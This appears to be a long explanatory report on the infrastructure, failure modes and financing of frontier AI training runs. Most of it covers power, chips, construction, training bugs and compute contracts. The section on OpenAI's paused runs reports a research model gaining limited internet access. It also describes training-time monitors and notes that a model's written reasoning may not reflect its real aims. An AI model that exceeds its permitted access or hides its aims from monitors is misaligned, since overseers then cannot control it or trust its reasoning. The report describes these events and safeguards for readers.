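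Growth at the largest sites is also about to slow. The biggest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from New Carlisle's present size to that level would mean doubling about every 17 months instead of every ten. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

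Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that if the trend in training compute continues, the largest run will need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents two years after the report's publication. In Epoch AI's June projections, the first site with that much capacity opens in November 2027. A delay at that site could force a developer to spread such a run over several sites or make it smaller.

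### Why training makes power demand swing

In a synchronous training run, GPUs draw close to their maximum power during the forward and backward passes. They then exchange gradients, and during any part of the exchange that does not overlap with calculation, their power use can fall almost to the idle level. All the GPUs resume calculating at the same time, so their peaks and dips in power use coincide, whereas in a data centre running many unrelated jobs they would partly cancel out.

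Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that the resulting swings in power demand can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. Saving a checkpoint or recovering from a failure can also cause them. Power plants cannot adjust their output fast enough to match these swings. According to NVIDIA, generators can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

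Regular power swings are more dangerous than isolated ones because of resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm can build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues measured a production job in which the variation was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Swings below about 1 cycle per second can excite oscillations between distant parts of a grid, and those between 1 and 2.5 can make neighbouring generators oscillate against each other. Swings at about 7 cycles per second or more can twist the shafts of turbine generators back and forth until the metal fatigues or breaks.

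In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused an oscillation on the power grid. The unit's output swung by about 200 megawatts until operators took it out of service. The oscillation caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that the power draw of a large training job could swing by much more.

Utilities can limit how fast a site's demand changes, how far it varies over short periods, and how much of the variation falls at dangerous frequencies. These limits differ between regions, so a training job acceptable at one site may not be at another. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites a guideline on the risks from large new loads that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation published in May 2026.

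Inference does not produce similar power swings, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Reinforcement learning spends much of its time on inference, generating attempts, so it should strain the grid less than pretraining.

### Smoothing the swings

The quickest remedy for swings in power demand is software that gives GPUs dummy calculations whenever their power use would otherwise drop. Microsoft's version, Firefly, checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and fills the gaps with matrix multiplications. It slows training by less than 5%, but the monitoring takes up processor time, and a fault in the filler program can crash the training job.

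Meta's version runs continuously. It measures how long its own instructions take and backs off when they slow down, since a slowdown suggests that training needs that part of the chip. Ardestani and colleagues found that it slowed training by less than 3% and removed the power pulses completely. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU for unneeded calculations, which would total 66 megawatts across 83,000 GPUs.

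NVIDIA builds a similar function into the GB200. Operators can set how fast a chip's power may rise or fall, a minimum power level, and how long the chip stays at that minimum after work stops. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Even with that minimum, demand can vary by 20% of rated power, because the GPU can briefly draw 110%. The function is therefore not enough if a utility allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts.

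The function also wears out. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use, which is partly why Oracle adopted filler software.

Batteries and capacitors avoid the waste by charging while GPUs communicate and discharging while GPUs calculate. This can also lower the site's peak demand. Choukse and colleagues favour placing them in each server rack because every rack has the same swings, so pooling storage for the whole site would save nothing. Demand changes most when a job starts or ends, and covering those changes would take very large and expensive storage. The researchers therefore recommend using the chips' own controls for those changes and storage for the regular swings.

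Energy storage in racks is less proven than software. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) tested a design at Stanford that kept power variations within grid limits without changing the training software. The prototype handled 10 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 GB200-generation GPUs uses more than 100.

Power smoothing can also interfere with recovery from failures. Salpekar and colleagues report that it caused one of the 45-second delays in Meta's large test, because the stall of all 98,000 GPUs triggered the cluster's power smoother. With a failure every 18 minutes, that delay alone would waste 4% of the cluster's time, equivalent to losing about 4,000 GPUs. Meta has since found a way to prevent the stall, but smoothing and fast recovery naturally conflict, because fast recovery means returning thousands of GPUs to full power at once.

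Choukse and colleagues also suggest changing the training so that GPUs do not all pause together. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, whose groups of chips keep calculating while they exchange updates, might reduce both the swings in power demand and the need for bandwidth.

### Getting connected

A site can be next to a large power station and still be unable to use its output. Amazon bought a data centre campus beside a 2.5-gigawatt nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a contract for up to 960 megawatts. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that two utilities had tried to limit the supply to 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement avoided the shared costs of the grid.

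Developers often begin with their own gas turbines because they can install them fairly quickly. The plan for Abilene was to start on gas and connect to the grid later. Diesel generators are common as a backup, but at gigawatt scale they could reach a US pollution threshold within hours, so they cannot run a site for long. Developers can also agree with the utility to cut a site's demand during the busiest 1–5% of the time, in return for power that would otherwise be unavailable. For a synchronous training run, these cuts would mean slowing or pausing the whole job.

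Waits for a grid connection vary greatly by place. Archdesk, a construction software company, quotes JLL Research estimates of about eight years for a new 50-megawatt site in London and ten in Amsterdam. Some developers avoid the queue. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest proposals from the first half of 2026 still call for generating all their power off the grid.

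Many announced sites do not open on time. SynMax, a data company that tracks construction, counted nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 gigawatts, that were supposed to open in 2026. It now expects around 200 to open that year, totalling about 10 gigawatts.

### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that longer construction times would slow the growth of AI companies' compute. Its argument starts from investors' uncertainty. Because nobody knows what a thousandfold expansion would earn, investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold one, wait for the results, and then decide on the next. Each expansion takes longer to deliver than the last because it requires bigger things to be built:

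| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

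From the first row to the last, investment grows about ten-thousandfold and lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one year per tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI also mentions eight months per tenfold increase, and thinks four months is plausible.

On the trend at the time, the value of OpenAI's computing hardware would have grown from $15 billion to $1 trillion by about 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. The growth amounts to less than two tenfold increases, so the longer wait for the last project would account for less than two years of the delay. The rest comes from delays that accumulate at each stage.

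The conclusion therefore depends heavily on investors waiting between stages. If each site takes two years to build but a company starts a larger one every year, its compute still grows every year. OpenAI has behaved more like this. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that work had begun on its Stargate sites across the US. OpenAI's spending has not slowed either. Epoch AI assumed it would grow 2.2-fold a year from about $13 billion in mid-2025, but OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026.

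Construction has also been quicker than Epoch AI's original argument implied. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt sites can take two years or less. Colossus 2 went from no operating capacity in February 2025 to 946 megawatts sixteen months later. The original argument used Meta's Hyperion as an example of a long lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking gives 2028. Construction times still vary widely, from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

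Other evidence better supports Epoch AI's argument. The planned sites imply slower growth through early 2028, and plans can fail after construction starts. Lordstown, Ohio, where one Stargate site is under way, has banned future data centres. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, although Epoch AI's data now list Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user. The longest lead time in the table, for new chip factories, has hardly been tested, since AI companies have only begun to spend on that scale. So far, longer lead times have not slowed the growth of compute, but they make shortages harder to correct quickly.

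### The forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, runs would reach that size in early 2029.

The power estimate starts from the largest Llama 3 model, which was trained on 16,000 GPUs that needed 27 megawatts including cooling. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI also estimated that one developer could have 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 2030 run, at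 about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would need proportionally fewer, about 22 million.

| | Needed for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Power, including cooling | 6 GW | About 1.2 GW at New Carlisle |
| H100-equivalents | 22 million | 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 |

Power supply for large-scale training is on track. Epoch AI expected single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt four years early. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 6 gigawatts in late 2028. At the slower pace of known plans, it would do so around the end of 2029. A developer could also combine several smaller sites. Chip efficiency is improving roughly as assumed, since Meta reports that the GB200 does twice as much work per watt as the H100.

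Chip supply is also growing fast enough. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would exceed 900 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, and one developer would need less than 3% of that capacity for the run. Sustaining that pace for four more years may require new chip factories.

Epoch AI did not predict that anyone would pay for such a run. At the two prices calculated for Anthropic's runs, it would cost $210 billion to $700 billion, though compute should be cheaper by then. Even the lower figure is more than four times what OpenAI has committed to spend on all its compute in 2026.

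## Risks that small test runs do not reveal

A developer with enough chips and electricity for a very large run will normally do it only once. At the two prices calculated for Anthropic's runs, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost between $0.5 billion and $1.8 billion, too much to repeat just to compare two designs. A test with a thousandth of the compute costs about a thousandth as much, so a hundred tests cost about a tenth as much as the full run. Developers therefore find out what works in small models on small clusters and assume that it will still work at full scale. Salpekar and colleagues call this standard practice, because almost no company can afford several full-scale experiments.

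Some failures in a large run are far more expensive than others. In a crash, a fault stops the program, and the run loses some time before it resumes from a checkpoint. In an unstable run, the program keeps working but the learning goes wrong. The loss jumps or climbs, or the gradients grow until the chips can no longer represent them and return NaN ("not a number"). Resuming from the latest checkpoint may reproduce the problem, so engineers often have to return to an earlier one and change a setting. The most expensive failure is a run that finishes without incident but produces a disappointing model, because the developer may discover this only after spending all the compute.

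### How developers extrapolate

Developers forecast the loss of a large run by fitting the power law loss = a × C^(−b), where C is compute, to the results of small runs. Small errors in the fit cause larger forecast errors the further the forecast extends beyond those runs. Suppose the fit gives b as 0.05 when the true value is 0.048. A run with 1,000 times the compute of the largest test would then end with a loss 1.4% higher than forecast, and making up the difference would take a third more compute.

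Anthropic's Science of Scaling team works on such questions. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, says in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that the results of useful experiments go to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. He also says that controlled experiments are hard because too many things change at once.

A forecast from small runs assumes that every run uses good settings for its size, and the best settings change with size. The learning rate, which controls how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step, is especially sensitive. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, training diverges. In a wider layer, each output adds up more terms, so the same change to every weight has a larger effect. A method called μP compensates by lowering the learning rate as layers widen.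 With the common Adam optimiser, a model whose layers are 9,216 numbers wide would use a ninth of the rate that suits a model 1,024 wide. Foreman warns that learning rates do not transfer between sizes without this adjustment.

Developers also test changes at progressively larger scales and keep only those that still help. Because the gains from separate changes multiply, combining many of them is both attractive and risky. Ten changes that each make training 10% more efficient would together make it 2.6 times as efficient, but only 1.6 times if five of them stopped working at full size.

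Each change can also introduce a bug. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, Dwarkesh passes on advice to combine improvements carefully, because random noise averages out over a long run while a small consistent bias accumulates. One example, which is hearsay, is that the chips used in the original training of GPT-4 summed values in a 16-bit number format. This format can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but just above that it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048 again, and a running total of ten thousand ones sticks there. Dwarkesh puts the sticking point at 1,024, which is too low by a factor of two. A small test that added only a thousand ones would have given the right answer and missed the bug.

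### What Meta could test without 100,000 GPUs

Meta tested its 100,000-GPU training system before the GPUs were available by using CPUs, which it has in far greater supply. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that replaces the parts of the program that need GPUs with imitations that run on CPUs. Many of these skip the arithmetic and pass along only the dimensions of the result, and simple CPU software handles the communication between chips. The rest of the system, including data loading, job scheduling, storage and logging, must handle as many participants as in a real run.

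The emulation exposed many bugs, including one in how replicas coordinate. At the start of each step, the replicas report which step they are about to train, so that the system can tell which are healthy and which have fallen behind. In an early version, this exchange took 9 seconds with 100,000 GPUs, nearly half as long as an ordinary training step. Engineers reduced it to 700 milliseconds, and it later took the same time on the real cluster.

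Emulation cannot find faults in code that runs on the GPUs, or in anything physical, such as the power smoother that delayed recovery in Meta's full-scale test. It also cannot show how well the model learns, because it does not train one.

Meta used 256 GPUs to study how losing replicas affects learning. It trained small models on 500 billion tokens and began shutting down replicas after the first 200 billion. In the harshest setting, it removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more than in an undisturbed run but eventually returned to the same path. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working smoothed out some of the fluctuation. With 11 of 12 replicas working, this lowers the rate to 96% of its usual value.

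The small models differed from the large one in architecture as well as size. They were mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters, whereas the full-scale test trained a dense model with several trillion. That test went as expected, but it was too short to reveal damage that would build up slowly and affect the finished model. Even Meta's timings of large restarts are mostly single measurements, although the time some steps take varies a lot between restarts.

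### OPT-175B and AuroraGPT

Meta published the logbook for OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2022, making it an unusually well-documented early case. Foreman counts 35 manual restarts in two months on about 1,000 A100 GPUs, or one every 41 hours, and the team cycled through more than 100 servers. The loss also diverged several times. According to Meta's paper on the model, the team recovered by lowering the learning rate and resuming from an earlier checkpoint, so it was still adjusting the training settings during the full run. Loss spikes also occurred in the training of BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B, two other large models of the period.

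Argonne National Laboratory had similar trouble in 2026 with AuroraGPT, a family of models it trains on Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel GPUs. Two training runs of 2-billion-parameter models finished, but a run of an 80-billion-parameter model broke down at step 14, after using about 6,100 node-hours, or roughly 12 hours on 512 servers.

The team had looked for a safe learning rate with short tests that raised the rate until training broke down. At 80 billion parameters, three optimisers using constant rates chosen this way failed at steps 5, 9 and 14. The one whose range of rates had looked safest failed first. The loss was still flat when the gradients became infinite, and it became infinite one step later. Foreman blames 16-bit arithmetic in very wide layers more than the learning rates, and recommends a cap on the size of the gradient and a long warm-up, in which the rate starts low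 and rises gradually. Raising the rate in proportion to the batch size, a common rule of thumb, made training fail at step 7 instead of step 29.

Short tests of the 2-billion-parameter model also gave a misleading ranking of optimisers. In a 1,000-step test with small batches, Muon had the lowest loss of the four optimisers (3.56) and SophiaG had the highest (4.72). In long runs with batches 128 times as large, SophiaG had the lowest loss and Muon diverged after about 1.1 trillion tokens. One of Aurora's main allocation programmes favours jobs that fill at least a fifth of the machine, which encourages large batches. Filling that many servers with model replicas can push the batch beyond its critical size.

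Another fault left the loss looking normal. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the precision of the stored weights. Some weights, used to rescale the values passing between layers, start at exactly 1. In the team's 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, but each update was only about 0.000016, so rounding erased every update and these weights stayed at exactly 1 until step 17,400. Most other weights start much closer to zero, where the format can represent smaller changes, so they learned normally and the loss kept falling.

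The team noticed the fault because the model's score on ARC-Easy, a test of simple science questions, stayed at about 27%, which is close to guessing. After the team began storing the weights in 32 bits, a 20-billion-parameter model reached 44% within 800 steps. The fix needed only about 10 extra gigabytes of memory at that size. Finding the fault took more work than fixing it, and regular benchmark tests during training would have exposed it much sooner.

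A small test did catch a different bug immediately. The 50-step test compares the results of each new software version with earlier results, to the last digit. An untrained model that guesses evenly among 256,128 possible tokens should have a loss of ln(256,128), or about 12.45. After a software update, the program reported 1.07 because it divided the loss by 12 without first adding up the contributions from 12 groups of chips. The model itself was learning correctly. Such checks are valuable when the software changes constantly, and the team merged 46 updates in seven weeks.

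Other faults depended on the number of machines. Saving checkpoints in the background reduces the delay to training, but when the 20-billion-parameter model ran on 512 servers, the saved data competed with training traffic on the same network and made the job fail. Limiting how many machines saved at once fixed the problem.

### Solar Open's eight-hour start

Storage also caused trouble for Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters from the Korean company Upstage. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the model's training on 60 servers, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Tests on two to four servers had shown no serious problem, but on all 60, loading the data at the start of training took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes.

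The program was supposed to read data in long, continuous stretches, but the storage system was receiving many small, scattered requests. Each server's traffic looked normal, but together the 60 servers overwhelmed the service that tracks where files are. Five organisations ran the cluster, and none could find the cause from its own records. Upstage's logs showed only a slow start, for example, and the storage company's measurements did not show which part of the program was sending the requests. The organisations found the cause by putting all their measurements on one timeline. Giving each process its own portion of the files and changing the storage system cut the start to under eight minutes.

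A single slow start wasted about 3,800 GPU-hours, which is small for a frontier run, but training restarts often. Lablup recorded 224 training sessions on multiple servers in 73 days. If each had begun with an eight-hour wait, the waits would have totaled 75 days.

Training also slowed as the cluster grew. Lablup reports that throughput fell from 5,500 tokens per second on 16 servers to 4,267 on 60. The developers recovered the speed by dividing the servers into six replicas of ten, which kept the heaviest communication within smaller groups. Some of the remaining problems arose because the B200 was new. Common software tools did not yet support the version of NVIDIA's software that the chips needed, and parts of the program failed to compile. The program itself also had a mismatch between number formats, and correcting it made training another 13.7% faster.

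### GPT-4.5

OpenAI prepared much more thoroughly for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, but still found serious faults during the training run. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on a podcast with several OpenAI staff, the project took about two years and at some point needed hundreds of people and nearly all of OpenAI's effort. Preparation began a year before training. The team did several very large trial runs and checked whether each improvement persisted as models grew. For the last six to nine months before the run, the researchers designing the model worked closely with the engineers building the system.

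OpenAI wanted GPT-4.5 to be ten times "smarter" than GPT-4, in the team's words. Its convention was that each whole version number meant about 100 times more compute, so half a version meant ten times more. None of its clusters could provide that much alone, so the company trained the model across several. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that this could not have been done on the GPT-4 software.

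The team began the run with known problems unsolved because fixing them all first would have delayed it unreasonably. Early in the run, hardware failed often and training was far slower than planned. At one point the projected time to completion was two years, but it fell as engineers fixed problems during training.

One fault in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 training run caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, seldom enough that the team could have ignored it. The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the correct explanation got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a basic summing function, which Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies as torch.sum, part of the widely used PyTorch library. OpenAI had written its own code for most operations and used PyTorch only for rare cases, one of which triggered a part of the function that few other users reach.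 Fixing the bug removed all the symptoms, including several that had seemed unrelated.

Small tests often miss such bugs because they are short. If a crash has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring at each step, a 100-step test will miss it about 90% of the time. Warning signs were hard to interpret even during the full run, where the team estimated that about half of the trends that looked alarming were harmless.

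The forecast of GPT-4.5's quality was more accurate than the forecast of its schedule. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used the Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. OpenAI's research chief also told Big Technology that the model matched what the name 4.5 implied.

Small test runs predicted GPT-4.5's loss well enough, but they could not show what other models would be on the market when it was ready. By the time it launched, OpenAI's o1 had shown that reinforcement learning could improve a model without a larger pretraining run. Many outsiders were disappointed with GPT-4.5. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, described its abilities as already behind those of competitors. It cost $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o.

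The team expected data and fault tolerance to limit the next tenfold increase. OpenAI was running short of some kinds of text data before it ran short of compute. Tootoonchian said the existing system was at the edge of what engineers could keep running, and wanted the network to handle its own faults, as OpenAI's MRC protocol now does. OpenAI did not immediately attempt another tenfold increase. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI still expected training compute to return to its earlier growth trend, though perhaps not for long.

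### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with nearly 2 trillion parameters that was still in training. The following month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the model's release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

Hardware was probably not Behemoth's main problem. Meta said it was pretraining the model on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues describe a job that used the same number of GPUs and, like Behemoth, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. They do not name the model, but if it was Behemoth, the run made progress 95–97% of the time.

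Dwarkesh reports a rumour that the Llama 4 models were underwhelming because, in training, each expert chose its tokens instead of each token being sent to the experts that suited it best. This method keeps the experts evenly loaded, but whether an expert picks a token then depends on the other tokens in the batch, including later ones in the same text. Those later tokens do not exist yet when the finished model writes an answer. The model has therefore learned with information that it will not have in use, and a good training loss may partly reflect that leak. Dwarkesh says he does not fully understand why such a small difference would do so much harm, and Meta has not confirmed the story.

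### Training runs that OpenAI paused

A developer can also stop a run because it decides that continuing is unsafe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI paused because of a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.

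Other restrictions added to the disruption from the pause. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of job before letting those jobs resume. In August, many Astra jobs were still waiting for stricter isolation from the internet and from other systems. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. This again requires extrapolating from small runs to a large one, and it is harder here because no established law predicts how a model's behaviour changes with scale.

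The new rules make further interruptions likely. Automated monitors check a model's actions during training and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Part of the monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real aims. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. If generating attempts takes 80% of a reinforcement learning run's compute, monitoring every attempt would increase the run's total compute by about 16%.

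A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, halted training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

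The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If both had interrupted a single 8.6-month run, they would have taken up about a tenth of it, more than Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost to hardware failures. Researchers can use the chips for smaller experiments during a pause, but the pause still delays the finished model.

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic announced the delay to its next pretraining run.

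## Paying for compute before the revenue is known

Customers sign large compute contracts long before they know what the capacity will earn. These contracts often require payment whether or not the customer uses the capacity, so a developer that pauses a training run may still have to pay for the chips.

The financing problem is that developers must order compute long before it earns revenue. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), and large data centres and power plants can take up to three years. Epoch AI calculates that the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. If the new chips spend that long training the model whose revenue is supposed to cover their cost, the first revenue from that model arrives 21 to 27 months after the order,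 or later if the chips need a new site that isn't ready. When the company places the order, nobody knows how good the model will be or what competitors will charge when that revenue starts.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November share sale, and its later amendments show how large the gap between compute commitments and revenue can be. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company owes $900.9 billion under purchase and lease contracts, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

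In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract with customers, less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

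### High costs, losses and cash

An expensive project can be easy to finance if its revenue is predictable, and a growing cost can become easier to afford if revenue grows faster. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion, but this was only 55% of revenue.

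Current losses are also a poor guide. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). It lost another $80 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because notes it had issued that convert into shares rose in value. In the same six months, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

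Anthropic also has large cash reserves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion. By 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion. The September total and the share sale together equal about half of the costs Anthropic expects to incur before the end of 2030. The rest must come from future revenue or new investors.

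### The final run and the spending around it

The run that produces a finished model accounts for little of this money. At the two prices calculated earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1–4% of Anthropic's compute spending for one quarter. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. The second figure is larger than the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion, so it probably includes researchers' pay and other research costs. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from the $8.9 billion leaves at least $6.5 billion of compute for other purposes, such as experiments, data generation, failed attempts and final runs.

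Cancelling a disappointing run saves little, because the company has already agreed to pay for the chips and can only use them for other work. Delay usually costs more. Anthropic is delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks. If its obligations for the coming year fall due evenly, about $8 billion will come due in that time, which is more than the run itself would cost by the higher of the two estimates based on Nesov's guess. The chips can do other work in the meantime and existing models still earn money, so the $8 billion is not a loss. But Anthropic must still make its payments on schedule, while any revenue that depends on the new model arrives six weeks later.

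### A worked example

A hypothetical company spends $40 billion a year on compute and $10 billion on everything else, and its revenue of $50 billion just covers both. It signs five-year contracts that start in two years and will raise its compute bill to $160 billion a year. When they start, its other costs will have doubled to $20 billion a year. It has $60 billion in reserve.

| Revenue growth by the time the contracts start | Annual revenue | Annual costs | Annual result | How long the reserve lasts |
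|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $100 billion | $180 billion | −$80 billion | 9 months |
| Threefold | $150 billion | $180 billion | −$30 billion | 2 years |
| Fourfold | $200 billion | $180 billion | +$20 billion | Not needed |

The company breaks even only if its revenue grows 3.6-fold. If revenue triples in two years, the company still goes bankrupt two years later unless growth continues or investors provide more money.

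If demand does grow fourfold, but a year late, revenue has only doubled when the contracts start, and the company loses $80 billion in the first year. Its reserve runs out after nine months, three months before the customers arrive, and it has to raise $20 billion when its results look worst. If it succeeds, it earns $20 billion a year for the next four years and recovers the loss just as the contracts expire. With demand on time, it would have made $100 billion over the same five years. A company can therefore fail even if it forecasts the size of the market correctly, because demand arrives a year later than it expected.

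The break-even point depends heavily on the starting margin. Anthropic's actual compute spending in the third quarter, $9.9 billion, is also close to $40 billion a year, but it was only 58% of revenue. With the other figures unchanged, a company with that ratio would start with $69 billion in revenue and break even at 2.6-fold growth.

Renting out spare capacity can also reduce the loss. xAI rented capacity in Colossus 1 to Anthropic, but it found that customer during a shortage. If demand for AI fell short across the industry, many companies would try to rent out chips at once, and rental prices would drop.

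### Buying too little

The same company could have committed to only $80 billion of compute a year. If each dollar of compute supports the same revenue as before, the company can serve $100 billion of demand, which exactly covers its costs. When demand grows fourfold, it turns away customers who would have paid another $100 billion.

In this example, buying too much costs $80 billion a year and buying too little costs $20 billion in missed profit. If the company thinks demand will either double or quadruple, the larger order is better on one year's profit alone only if the chance of quadrupling is above 80%. That calculation leaves out the customers who switch to a competitor and stay there, and the effect on research, since a company short of compute has to choose between serving customers and training the next model. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according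 to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

A company that has ordered too little compute can still rent more at short notice and serve all its customers, but the higher price may wipe out its profit. If the extra compute would have cost $80 billion under a long contract, the company only breaks even at a 25% premium and loses $20 billion at a 50% premium.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, even though revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year ones, and had taken $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme. Anthropic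 does not give the size of the premium for short-term compute, but a premium of only 13% would have added as much to its costs as the whole operating loss.

### Amodei's caution and OpenAI's memo

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had accepted the risk of such a shortage in advance. EconoTimes reports that he said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a slow-growth scenario near the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. A company that plans this way should expect demand to exceed its plan about nine times in ten. In return, it can survive the tenth case, for which Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" if a company has bought too much compute.

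Amodei also criticised unnamed competitors for taking too much risk. He described some as "YOLO-ing", slang for betting recklessly, and said in February 2026 that some seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, calls OpenAI the obvious target and describes the company's reply in a memo to its investors that spring.

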